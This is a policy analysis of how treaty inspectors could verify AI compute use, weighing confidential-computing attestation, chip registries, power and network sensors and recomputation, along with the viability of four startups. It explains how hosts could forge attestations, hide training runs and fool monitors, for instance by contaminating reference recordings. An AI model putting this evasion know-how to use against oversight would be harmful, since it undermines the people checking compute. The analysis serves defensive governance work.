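The scheme depends on the seed staying secret, because whoever holds it can compute the key for every version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. But the scheme is supposed to keep new versions trustworthy even after somebody has broken an old one. An inspectorate would therefore have to refuse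 all Milan processors.

TEE.fail creates a similar problem for Intel, because the stolen keys came from fully updated machines, which no rule about versions would exclude. Intel can revoke a key once it learns of the theft, but this works best against thieves who publish or sell keys, because a cheating state has no reason to report a theft.

Patches also take time to arrive. AMD sends most of them to server makers, which prepare updates for their own products, and the host then has to install them. Researchers reported the Staleus flaw to AMD in September 2025, server makers received the main fixes about two to three months later, and the public learned of the flaw in June 2026. The fixes came reasonably quickly, but one of the affected processors had been on sale since November 2022. A state with good hardware researchers could have found the flaw in those three years and used it until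 the patch arrived.

Hosts can defend against some attacks by changing a processor setting. The StackWarp attack, for example, depends on a feature that lets two programs share a processor core, and *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that leaving this feature on undermines SEV-SNP's guarantees. A treaty could require hosts to turn it off, though this would slow their processors somewhat.

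### Registering known machines

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from specific processors known to be in secure places. Without that restriction, an attestation doesn't show who physically controls the machine. Google publishes the firmware that starts its CVMs, and the Ritual engineer points out that anyone could run it in a basement and produce an Intel attestation that looks as if it came from Google.

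Two projects aim to add this information. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a specific processor. Resetting the processor changes its identifier, and the old statement no longer applies, so an operator can recover after a theft. When the engineer wrote, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent. In the other project, Proof of Cloud, human witnesses check that a processor is where its provider says it is. Each processor needs a separate check, which would be slow for a large data center.

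A treaty could borrow both ideas, with the inspectorate signing the statements instead of the operator. Inspectors would also record which GPUs belong to which server. A key taken from an unregistered processor would then be useless, so forgeries could come only from vulnerable processors on the list, rather than from any vulnerable processor in the world.

However, the host still owns the registered machines and can attack one after the inspectors leave. Registration therefore protects a treaty only if someone also watches the machines.

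### Joint guards and sealed servers

Occasional inspections would not be enough. Accounts of TEE.fail put the time it takes at between three and fifteen minutes, and the host can remove the device once it has the key. Suppose inspectors spent an hour a week beside a server, at random times. Their chance of being there during a fifteen-minute attack at some other random time is about

52 × 75 / 525,600 ≈ 0.7%,

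where 75 minutes is the period in which the attack could start and still overlap with a visit, and 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. In practice the chance would be close to zero, because the host would wait for the inspectors to leave. DDRop requires the device to stay in place, so inspectors would be more likely to find it.

Continuous joint guarding would work better. The host and the inspectorate could each control one lock on the server room, and an inspector could be present whenever a technician opened a machine. A site with 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers has 12,500 servers. If 1% of them needed repair each month, a small permanent team of inspectors could supervise the 125 or so repairs. The host might object more to having foreign inspectors permanently on site than to the cost.

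Tamper-evident enclosures would reduce the number of people needed. A seal or sensor on each server would show if somebody had opened it, and a more elaborate enclosure could then erase the keys, as some hardware security modules do. AI servers are awkward to seal because they need heavy cooling, many cables and regular repairs. Inspectors would also have to seal them before the host had unsupervised access. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that somebody could add a device or swap a memory module during delivery. A seal applied afterwards would not reveal this, so inspectors would need to open and examine at least a random sample of servers on arrival.

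Locks and seals don't prevent the software attacks, which a host can launch remotely. To prevent those, the inspectors would also have to approve the hypervisor and the BIOS and ensure that the host couldn't replace them. AMD's processors have a feature that restricts a machine to BIOS software signed by its manufacturer, but Shen and Qin report that most motherboard makers leave it off and that part of their attack on Milan can bypass it.

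If inspectors guarded the machines and controlled the host's software, they would no longer need enclaves to keep out an operator with unlimited access. The enclaves would mainly hide the model's weights from the inspectors and the test questions from the host. Current hardware is better suited to this narrower job than to the one the firms advertise.

### New memory protection and open hardware

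Chip makers could remove the weakness behind the physical attacks by redesigning memory encryption. Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers had stronger protection, but for no more than 512 megabytes of memory. To cover up to a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up some of that protection, and current server processors can't tell whether encrypted data is the latest version or an old copy. Restoring the stronger protection at that scale is a research problem, and would help only machines built afterward.

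Existing options don't solve the problem for inspectors. Intel's TDX has a stricter memory mode that customers can turn on. In the DDRop experiments, it prevented the attacker from reading other people's CVMs, but the attacker could still forge the measurement of its own CVM. The mode therefore protects a cloud customer's data but still allows the attack that a treaty host would want to use. AMD's newer processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. The Mior attack worked with this feature on, and TEE.fail bypassed it through physical access.

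A more ambitious plan is to build enclaves from open designs, which would also help address objections to the chip makers' nationality. The Trustless TEE Initiative is exploring processors that regenerate their keys from tiny variations in the silicon, so that probing the chip tends to destroy the key. It is also working on ways to check a finished chip against its published design without damaging it. The signing component alone is a four-year program, and a complete processor still needs a feasibility study. Even if the work succeeds, someone would still have to make a version fast enough for AI or connect the open processor securely to GPUs that are not open.

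### What a software startup could add

The four firms could supply the software that makes patching and registration useful, but none could supply guards, redesign memory encryption or manufacture a chip. Contrast already lets a verifier set minimum firmware versions and list approved processors, and Fortanix's key service could refuse keys to machines on a revocation list. Contrast's developer or Fortanix could also build a registry that records which GPUs inspectors saw in each server and rejects any other combination.

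A startup could also help inspectors respond to newly discovered attacks. If its software stored every signed report with the exact firmware and microcode versions, inspectors could search the archive when a flaw like Mior was found and list the machines and dates that might have been affected. They couldn't determine from the list whether anyone had cheated, but they could use it to decide what to investigate. The startup could do this without cooperation from AMD or Intel.

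The firms' most useful contribution might be software for repeating work on a second machine. Inspectors could pick a small part of a declared job at random, run it again on hardware in their own custody and compare the results. A forged attestation would not help the host pass, because the inspectors would be checking the output. The Ritual engineer notes that correctness becomes easier to ensure as more independent parties run the same job, since one honest machine is enough to expose a discrepancy. But secrecy becomes harder, the engineer adds, since every extra machine could leak. Under a treaty, the host's weights would have to enter an enclave on the inspectors' premises. The inspectors would then have physical access to the enclave, and the host would have to worry about them using a $159 device to extract the weights.

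## What attested enclaves cannot show about the rest of a data center

Even if every chip and program worked as intended and no host could forge an attestation, inspectors would know only that certain approved workloads had run, not what else had run. A host with 10,000 GPUs could serve an approved model on 9,900 of them and train a forbidden one on the other 100, and every attestation the inspectors received would be genuine.

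### Accurate, policy-adherent and complete

Gloria Z imagines a company that declares everything its data center does. Each log entry records that at a certain time a server ran model M on input X and produced output Y, with hashes in place of the confidential data. Inspectors then have to check that the log is accurate, that the jobs followed the treaty's policies, and that the log is complete, apart from an amount of computing too small to matter.

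A secure enclave would help a lot with accuracy and policy adherence, but it can't establish completeness, because the software in the enclave can't observe the rest of the machine. Gloria Z points out that a hypervisor could start a second confidential virtual machine (CVM) beside the monitored one, running a different model or lacking monitoring, and neither CVM would detect the other.

### How much computing inspectors could leave unexplained

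In Gloria Z's example, a data center has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the declarations omit 1% of that capacity. The missing GPUs perform

0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second,

so they reach 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set its limit on training runs at that total in its proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

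Scher and Thiergart call the general method compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the register, and the data center then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations over a year of 31.5 million seconds, the unexplained share of capacity has to stay below

10²⁴ / (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 0.32%.

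That is the equivalent of 32 GPUs, which fit in four servers.

Both calculations assume full utilization, meaning each hidden GPU performs 10¹⁵ useful operations every second. Real training falls well short of a chip's peak. At 40% utilization, the run would take 289 days and the tolerance would rise to about 0.8%. Newer GPUs are faster than those in the example, which lowers the tolerance again.

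The tolerance also depends on the size of the site and on the treaty's limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that ban training above a fixed total number of operations: one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table gives the share of capacity that inspectors could leave unexplained for a year under each limit, again at full utilization.

| Limit on a training run | Site with 10,000 GPUs | Site with 100,000 GPUs |
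|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 0.32% | 0.032% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 10²⁷ operations | The whole site could not reach the limit | 32% |

Fairly crude accounting would be enough for a limit of 10²⁷. But developers keep getting the same abilities from less computing, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect a treaty would have to lower its limit over time. A host could also split a hidden run among several sites, so the tolerance applies to a country's combined capacity.

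### Attestation from every chip

Inspectors could count the GPUs in a building, demand an attestation from each one, and treat any that didn't respond as suspicious. But with a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the average GPU in the 10,000-GPU example could be unaccounted for only about 28 hours a year, and repairs and restarts might use up much of that. Inspectors would therefore need some other proof that an unresponsive GPU was off. They would also have to send challenges often and unpredictably, because an attestation covers only one moment.

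Inspectors also cannot yet make a host run only attested software. Baker and colleagues propose a permanent secure boot that would produce a certificate for every job, but the chip's system software would have to recognize models and programs that the host had deliberately disguised, which they list as an open problem.

This method is the closest to what the four firms sell. But Fortanix's and Edgeless Systems' software checks workloads that request a key or try to join a deployment, and a GPU running a hidden job does neither. Either firm could build a registry of inspected chips to identify the GPUs that had done neither. Only the chip maker could add permanent secure boot.

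### Counters on the chip

Chips count many of the operations they perform, so inspectors could investigate a GPU that had done far more work than its declared jobs needed. But Gloria Z cites attacks that used these counters to infer protected data, and NVIDIA's confidential mode turns off detailed profiling.

Coarser readings, such as power and memory use, may be enough to recognize training. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers based on such readings against deliberate evasion. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes a classifier that uses a GPU's own telemetry and that its developers tested against evasion. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that this classifier reached 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU. But it detected only 43% of the training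 when an operator who knew how it worked mixed a light form of fine-tuning with other work. The telemetry is also reported by the host's own software, so a cheating host could alter the numbers.

Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes a more independent source, a small open-source chip beneath the GPU's memory that would monitor the traffic and attest to the workload. Chip makers would have to build it into future GPUs. The four firms could process readings from any of these sources, but they don't control how the hardware produces them.

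### Power sensors

A sensor outside the chip doesn't depend on the host's software. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. Kimpson trained a statistical model only on the permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

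These results depend on trustworthy reference recordings, which inspectors have to make on the host's machines. Kimpson mixed 18 windows (90 seconds) of training into the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training in a run where inference and training shared the GPU. It still flagged undisguised training, so a trial of that alone would not have exposed the problem.

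The experiment used one GPU and a small model, so inspectors don't yet know how well the method works across thousands of GPUs. It may also work less well where the host declares some training, because a forbidden run could draw about the same current as a permitted one. Measurements of a whole building are even cruder. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

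Baker and colleagues would also use sensors for accounting, by checking whether the chips took longer or drew more power than the declared jobs required. Inspectors would need to know how efficiently each job could have run, which is another unsolved problem. If they couldn't tell whether the declared jobs had used 40% or 41% of the site's peak capacity, the uncertainty would be about three times the 0.32% tolerance.

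The four firms' attestation products are software, so inspectors would have to get the probes elsewhere. A firm like Fortanix could still write the program that matches sensor readings with attested jobs.

### Network taps

Inspectors could instead record what enters and leaves the data center. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a gateway for the connections between an AI cluster and the outside world:

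1. The gateway rewrites parts of each message's header and changes its timing, so that the host can't use either to smuggle out data.
2. It hashes the contents and sends the inspectors only the hashes.
3. A passive optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the host can confirm that no secrets are leaving.
4. The host stores the original data. The inspectors later choose hashes at random, and the host has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared jobs.

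Unlike enclaves, this design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, which is a big advantage. A hidden job could still run, but the design is meant to stop the host from sending the results out through the cables. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying them out on a disk. Taps between the chips could observe the hidden job more directly, but Baker and colleagues say the strongest version would require redesigning hardware close to the chips.

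Nobody has built the full gateway, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months. Ordinary taps are a mature technology. Cankaya mentions in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that Deutsche Börse, which operates the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices from the network-equipment company Arista to copy and timestamp traffic. Arista and similar companies are more natural suppliers of taps than the four startups.

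The gateway can still work with encrypted traffic if the host stores the keys for the secure facility to use later. But Edgeless Systems' Privatemode keeps those keys from the host, so the enclave would have to give them to the facility. Customers might object if the company added that function.

A simpler approach restricts the network. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and slow connections to everything else. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run. This might be enough for a treaty with a high limit on training compute. But a group of 128 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 90 days without exchanging data with other groups.

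### Memory challenges

A hidden job also needs memory. Inspectors could send a GPU a calculation that it can finish in time only if the declared model is already in its memory. They could also fill a machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for another model, and ask for random pieces of the data to check that it is still there.

These tests depend on precise timing. Cankaya estimates that a server can read its own main memory in about 100 nanoseconds but needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. An unusually slow answer could reveal that the host had stored the data elsewhere. Filling the memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks hours, so inspectors couldn't do this very often.

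The method is at an early stage. The engineering company Amodo Design has run initial experiments with wiping memory, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. An enclave could run the program that answers the challenges, and any of the four firms could help package it. The clock would have to be in a device the inspectors control.

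### Recomputing a sample

Inspectors can test declarations by running a few of the jobs again. If a share p of the declarations is false, then n random checks find at least one false declaration with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Cankaya calculates that if 1,000 checks find no mismatch, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than 0.30% of the declarations are false. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data center. This result is just within the 0.32% tolerance, but only if inspectors choose jobs in proportion to their declared computing use. Otherwise a host could put all its false claims into a few very large jobs that the sample would probably miss.

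Recomputation also tests only the jobs on the list. It can expose a host that claims 1,000 GPU-hours for a job that needed 900 and uses the other 100 for something else. But a job that the host leaves off the list can never be sampled, so inspectors need an independent estimate of total compute from sensors or taps.

A second run of the same job may also give slightly different numbers, because GPUs round differently depending on the chip, the software and the number of requests they process together. Cankaya has shown that inspectors can exactly reproduce one small language model's output if the host records these details, but the software is a proof of concept and not yet efficient.

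Gloria Z describes running the repeated jobs in confidential virtual machines, which Contrast or Armet AI could manage. Because rival states are unlikely to trust commercial chip makers, Cankaya prefers isolated machines that come from at least three separate supply chains and compare their answers before releasing anything. That design would not need the four firms.

The methods don't all have to be precise, because a state that wants to cheat in secret fails if inspectors catch it once. Suppose a combination of methods had a 2% chance each day of detecting the 116-day run in Gloria Z's example. If the days were independent, the chance of detecting it before it finished would be

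1 − 0.98¹¹⁶ ≈ 90%.

But the days probably wouldn't be independent. Cankaya warns that a host could practice on a copy of the monitoring equipment, and a trick that worked on the first day would probably keep working.

### Why customers have not asked for this

A hospital that rents a protected server wants to know that its patients' records are safe. It has no reason to care whether the cloud provider is training a model on the next rack, and would be alarmed if other tenants could find out what it was running. Chip makers therefore design confidential virtual machines (CVMs) to keep tenants from observing each other. A complete account of a data center's workloads would require the provider to reveal something about every customer's activity, and customers pay confidential-computing firms to prevent roughly that kind of disclosure.

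Customers care whether a provider runs the promised software, so commercial demand improves the tools for verifying accuracy and policy adherence. Demand for tools that verify completeness would probably have to come from a legal requirement. Deutsche Börse's taps, for example, operate under EU financial rules that require timestamped records for audits. A treaty could create a similar market for compute accounting, but none of the four firms has much reason to build for that market until one exists.

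### Data centers that nobody has declared

None of these methods works in a building that inspectors don't know about. A hidden data center with 100 GPUs would equal the missing 1% in Gloria Z's example and could reach 10²⁴ operations in the same 116 days. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 NVIDIA H100s fit in a 12-meter container, and their cooling equipment looks like that of an ordinary commercial building.

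Satellite images can reliably reveal data centers from about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because sites of that size need conspicuous cooling towers or chillers. But that many H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours at full utilization. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out that a state was deliberately concealing a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

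Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for buildings. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. MIRI's proposed treaty would use sales records, electricity data and inspections to look for undeclared sites.

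One of the four firms could run the database of known chips, but its enclave software would have no contact with chips that are unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip makers could build chips that slow down unless they receive regular proof of compliance, which would make a hidden data center much less useful. This would not affect the millions of chips already sold without that feature.

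## Who buys the products and whether the firms will last

An inspectorate that built its checks on one of these products would need someone to maintain the product for as long as the agreement lasted, possibly for decades. Opaque shows how quickly a supplier can disappear. In February, according to OPAQUE (2026), investors put $24 million into the company at a valuation of about $300 million. In June, the company announced version 3.0 of its platform and planned a general release for July (OPAQUE, 2026). By October, Anthropic had taken over Opaque's team. A customer who signed a contract in July would have been unsure about three months later who would fix new security flaws.

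### Funding and size

Opaque was not the poorest of the four firms.

| Firm | Founded | Latest known funding round | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortanix | 2016 | $90 million, September 2022 | $122–135 million |
| Anjuna | 2018 | $25 million, August 2024 | about $67 million |
| Opaque | 2021 | $24 million, February 2026 | $55.5 million |
| Edgeless Systems | 2020 | about €5 million, March 2023 | about €6.5 million |

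Fortanix is the largest. When it announced its last round, Fortanix (2022) reported more than 225 employees and over $122 million raised in total, while SecurityWeek's *Data Security Firm Fortanix Raises $90M Series C* put the total at $135 million. Anjuna (2024) described its $25 million as an extension of an earlier round. SecurityWeek's *Cloud Application Security Firm Anjuna Raises $30 Million* put Anjuna's total after that earlier round at $42 million, so the company has raised about $67 million if it raised nothing in between. Neither Fortanix nor Anjuna gave a valuation. Opaque's earlier rounds raised $9.5 million in 2021 and $22 million in 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Opaque raises $24M at $300M valuation for ‘confidential AI’ platform* (2026).

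Edgeless Systems is much smaller. Felix Schuster, a former Microsoft researcher, and Thomas Tendyck founded it in April 2020, and it first raised €1.45 million, according to HGI's *Edgeless Systems raises €1.45m to build open-source stack for confidential computing*. Edgeless Systems (2023) announced a later round of €5 million. The company then had 15 employees, according to Osborne Clarke, a law firm that advised on the deal. Tech.eu gives a higher total of €7.6 million, but it probably counts one round twice, since it lists two rounds of €1.4 million eight days apart with mostly the same investors.

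These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the firms earn. If a company has cash C, yearly expenses E and yearly revenue R, its money lasts for

T = C / (E − R) years.

If each Fortanix employee costs $200,000 a year, including overheads, the company's expenses would be $45 million a year, and the $90 million would have run out in two years without revenue. But Fortanix was still announcing partnerships in November 2026, more than four years after the round. Unless it has cut staff or raised money without announcing it, its customers have probably been paying roughly half of its costs or more.

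If Edgeless Systems spent €100,000 a year per employee, or €1.5 million in total, its €5 million would have lasted until about mid-2026. It has kept releasing software, so it presumably has some revenue too. According to Tech.eu's automated estimate, its next funding round is overdue compared with similar companies, but it may not need one if it earns enough.

A treaty organization could easily support a startup that ran short of money, since a team of 15 would cost about as much per year as 50 high-end AI chips. Acquisition is harder to guard against, because a buyer that wants the engineers can outbid the treaty organization. Opaque lost its team only eight months after raising money.

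### Customers, partners and investors

Startups have good reasons to blur the line between customers and partners. Opaque listed the software company ServiceNow, Anthropic, the debt buyer Encore Capital and the consultancy Accenture as "customers and partners", without separating the two groups. Its investors could also be partners, and the head of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute described the institute as both. In June Opaque also reported "active engagements" with financial institutions, software companies and national AI projects, but it named none of them, and an engagement could be anything from a sales trial to a working system.

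Fortanix has the most convincing customer list. In 2022 it reported more than 125 customers, including dozens of Fortune 500 companies and several US government agencies. Bloomberg Law's *Goldman Sachs Backs Data Startup Fortanix in $90 Million Round* (2022) names Google and PayPal among them. But the count is four years old, and it doesn't separate companies that use Fortanix to manage encryption keys from those that run AI in enclaves. Key management is an older and larger business, so the number of customers running AI in enclaves may be much smaller.

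Fortanix's recent announcements are mostly about partnerships. It made its Armet AI platform available on Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers but didn't name any buyers (Fortanix, 2025). In March 2026 it launched a service with the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS, according to a news item in a job listing, Simplify's *Software Engineer*. In July Fortanix agreed to protect AI workloads in data centers run by L&T Vyoma, which serves Indian companies and government bodies (Evertiq's *L&T Vyoma, Fortanix partner to deliver confidential computing*, 2026). In November Fortanix announced a joint product with Rafay Systems for smaller cloud companies and national AI clouds (Rafay Systems' *Rafay and Fortanix Help Neoclouds, Sovereign AI Clouds and Enterprises Deliver Confidential*, 2026). These deals give Fortanix more ways to reach customers but don't show how many it has reached.

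Anjuna said in 2024 that its bookings and customer base had more than doubled in a year, but it didn't give the starting figures, so it may still have had few customers. It later launched Overwatch, which controls what AI agents may do, and cited successful work with banks and governments (Anjuna, 2026). In the announcement, Anjuna described the product as available but also invited companies to join an early feedback phase, so Overwatch probably had few users in production at the time.

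### The users closest to verification work

Among the buyers, governments, hospitals and banks have the needs most like an inspectorate's, because they handle confidential data on machines that somebody else may control. The table separates systems in use from tests and demonstrations.

| User or purpose | Firm | What it protects | From whom | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant for civil servants in North Rhine-Westphalia | Edgeless Systems | Officials' prompts and documents | Cloud, model and service providers | In use, possibly as a pilot |
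| Language models for the US Navy | Anjuna | The Navy's inputs | Whoever runs the machines | Test |
| Private search for US agencies | Fortanix | The analyst's identity and query | Whoever runs the database | Demonstration |
| German health records | Fortanix | Patients' records | People without approved access | Demonstration |
| Detection of financial crime | Fortanix | Each bank's customer data | The other participants | Demonstration |

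The German assistant is the clearest case of a government relying on one of these products. The state's IT agency wanted to help thousands of employees summarize and search documents, but it didn't have enough GPUs of its own and couldn't send sensitive data to an ordinary cloud service. The consultancy Capgemini therefore built the assistant to send encrypted prompts to Privatemode, which runs the Llama 3.3 model in an enclave (windpress.info). Capgemini and Edgeless Systems, which both profit from the project, provided this account and didn't make clear how many officials were using the assistant.

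The Navy has tested Anjuna's software, but the test doesn't show that the Navy went on to buy anything. *Anjuna Security*, by Anjuna investor M Ventures, describes the company as working with NVIDIA to deploy language models for the Navy. Anjuna's own announcement describes a test in which the Navy ran Llama 3 on confidential H100 GPUs and could set up a protected environment in less than an hour. This is useful evidence that a military user can operate the software. But Llama 3's weights are public, so the test didn't show that the Navy would trust an enclave with a secret model.

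Fortanix's private search, described in a submission to the US government on privacy technology (Fortanix, 2022), is technically the closest to an inspection. It would let an analyst search public data and combine the results with restricted data without revealing the query. Inspectors would likewise want to keep their test questions secret from a host. But a host that wants to pass a test has a strong reason to open its own servers and attack the enclave, while the operator of a public database has little reason to do so.

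The financial-crime work also resembles a treaty in that several parties contribute data they don't want to reveal. Fortanix argued that this approach would let police detect crime across borders without reading the records or overriding other countries' data rules. But a bank usually has other legal duties to report accurately, and other authorities can examine its books. A state that understated its chip inventory might face no such check.

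### Why commercial demand might pay for verification

Gloria Z argues that a treaty organization won't have to pay for most of the technology if ordinary customers do. Governments may be unable to make AI companies build auditing into their systems quickly, so it would help if the companies could make money from it. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the startup Tinfoil already run private AI services in enclaves. To show that they can't read users' data, they need to let the user's software check an attestation and let outsiders examine the code behind it.

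A treaty auditor would do nearly the same thing. A company could let the auditor request attestations from all its deployments and check them against approved code without seeing any user's conversations. The company could also add rules to the code, such as requiring every prompt to pass through a safety filter or the server to log how much computing each job used. The auditor would mainly need a checklist for infrastructure that already existed. Writing one would be far easier than persuading companies to install something that costs money and brings in no customers.

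The products support much of this argument. Contrast's reproducible builds, Opaque's signed receipts and the version of Seaglass for customers' own servers did not require a treaty. Azoulay-Rozanes presents that version of Seaglass partly as a way to prove compliance. An inspectorate that commissioned all three from scratch would probably have waited years for them.

Commercial demand has grown more slowly than the firms hoped. Fortanix told the US government in 2022 that organizations which saw the benefits of confidential computing often delayed using it because they feared it might not satisfy federal privacy rules. Many also lacked staff with the necessary skills. GPUs with confidential computing have since made the technology much more useful for AI, and private AI services have created a new reason to buy it. But Fortanix's submission shows that even ordinary customers may need a rule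 before they buy.

### What customers will not pay for

The weakness in the argument is that customers pay for protection against the attackers they face. Suppose a hospital would lose L dollars if somebody stole its records, and that a particular kind of attack has a yearly probability p. It should pay no more than

p × L

per year to prevent that attack. If L is $10 million and the chance that a rogue administrator steals the records is 1%, the hospital should pay up to $100,000 a year for an enclave. If the chance that the cloud provider attaches a device to the server's memory is one in 100,000, protection against that attack is worth $100 a year to the hospital. A firm with 125 such customers could earn at most $12,500 a year from the improvement, which wouldn't pay for one engineer.

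The numbers are invented, but the gap between them explains a lot about the products on sale. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees, which customers can accept because they choose a provider they mostly trust.

Military customers do face attacks from foreign intelligence services. *How Anjuna and Confidential Containers Can Help Deliver America's Cyber Priorities* (Bower, 2026) makes Anjuna's case to US defense officials. It describes threats such as compromised hosts and administrators with too much access, and mentions coalitions whose members need to share infrastructure without exposing their data or algorithms. A defense ministry would pay well for protection against a state that breaks in over the network, and treaty inspectors could use that protection too. But the ministry guards its own buildings, so it has much less need to protect a server from its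 owners, except perhaps where an enemy might capture the machine or an ally might look inside.

Customers do pay for physical protection in one part of the market. Fortanix's key-management product can run on tamper-resistant hardware, and banks have bought such hardware for decades, partly because their regulators and card networks require it. So a strict enough rule can create a market for equipment that resists tampering by its owner. A similar rule might create demand for sealed AI servers, but they would still be just as hard to build.

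Gloria Z identifies complacency as another problem. Operators tend to neglect checks that slow them down. They skip updates, ignore revoked keys or replace a real comparison of hashes with a perfunctory signature check. An ordinary customer may never notice, because most of the time nobody is attacking, but a cheating state would look for these lapses. An inspectorate that reused commercial infrastructure would therefore have to pay for its own regular tests, even if it got the software cheaply.

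### Who would pay under a treaty

The inspectorate could buy the software itself, or the treaty could require hosts to buy it. Charging the hosts would raise more money, since AI companies are richer than international organizations, but the supplier would then depend on the companies being inspected. If it reported too many failed attestations, it might lose its contract to a more lenient competitor. Credit-rating agencies have the same problem, because they collect their fees from the companies whose debt they rate.

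To avoid this, hosts could pay the inspectorate a fee for each server, and the inspectorate could choose the supplier. At $1,000 per server per year, a site with 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would pay $12.5 million a year. That is about 0.4% of the GPUs' $3 billion cost, at $30,000 each, and half of Anjuna's last funding round. Contracts for a handful of such sites would greatly increase the revenue of any of the four firms.

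The trouble is that the firms can't plan around a contract that may never exist. If states had a 5% chance of reaching such an agreement in any given year, a startup with enough money for three years would have a chance of

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

of seeing one before the money ran out. Its investors would sensibly tell it to sell to banks. A government that wanted the technology ready in advance would have to pay for the unprofitable parts now, such as sensor integration, a registry of inspected chips or an independent analysis of each firm's protocols.

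A sudden agreement would bring the opposite problem, too much demand. The 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts would fill about 2.5 million eight-GPU servers. If one server in a thousand needed help with its attestation software each month, the supplier would receive about 2,500 requests. The members of a 15-person team would each have to handle about eight requests every working day while also writing the software. Fortanix's partnerships look more valuable in that case, because companies such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise and L&T Vyoma have people who can install and repair machines in many countries.

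The buyer could also protect itself against the supplier's failure or sale by requiring the firm to leave its source code and build instructions with an independent agent, who would release them if the firm stopped maintaining the product. Contrast's code is already public, but the inspectorate would still need the right to use it and engineers who understood it. Opaque's case suggests that both matter. Its TRACE specification has moved to the Linux Foundation, but users of the platform would still need technical support, and the engineers who know it best now work for another company.

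### Political demand today

Governments already encourage the use of confidential computing for purposes other than arms control. The projects in Canada, India and North Rhine-Westphalia aim to use AI without exposing national data to foreign or commercial operators. Bower also points to the White House's cybersecurity strategy, which calls for secure AI systems, and argues that Anjuna's product would help provide them. In all of these cases the government is the customer whose secrets need protection, but under a treaty it would also be the party whose compliance is being checked.

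Fortanix has asked for rules that would help it sell more. In a 2022 submission, it urged the US government to name confidential computing in privacy laws and to publish model designs that satisfy them. It also complained that no national or international policy guided the industry's work on common attestation standards. A treaty would need such standards too, because inspectors can't write a separate set of rules for every supplier.

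In the same submission, Fortanix argued that a regulator should be able to examine and verify the code an AI system runs, and that enclaves allow this. Opaque made a similar promise in its June announcement, saying that a regulator could check AI agents' actions from signed records. Both companies were describing checks on a known workload, and neither addressed the harder question of what a state's other chips are doing.

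AI companies are due to appoint outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would include independent checks on AI developers. Both kinds of check can be done without attested computing. Auditors can read internal documents, interview staff and run tests on a company's own systems, as they do in other industries, and a cooperating company may see no reason to offer more.

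Attestation would become useful if the auditors needed evidence that didn't depend on the company's cooperation. They might want to know whether the model they tested in March was still the one customers were using in June. An audit standard that required signed proof of this would give Fortanix or Edgeless Systems a market well before any treaty. It would also let inspectors see how the tools perform when the company being checked wants a different result.

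## Ownership, jurisdiction and trust between rival states

An AI company and its auditor are usually under the same government, so a court can settle a dispute over the auditor's software. Rival states have no such court, and each will suspect any supplier that the other recommends. The inspecting state fears that the software will miss cheating, and the inspected state that it will leak secrets. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, checks built into hardware are particularly attractive where it is hard to find a third party that everyone trusts.

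However, enclaves also introduce third parties. A state that accepts an attestation through one of these products may be trusting the firm that sells it, the code the firm wrote, and the chip maker whose keys certify the result. The state can stop depending on the firm by running its own copy of the software, and it can read and rebuild the code if the firm publishes it, but it has no comparable way to find out who else holds the chip maker's keys.

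### Where the firms are exposed

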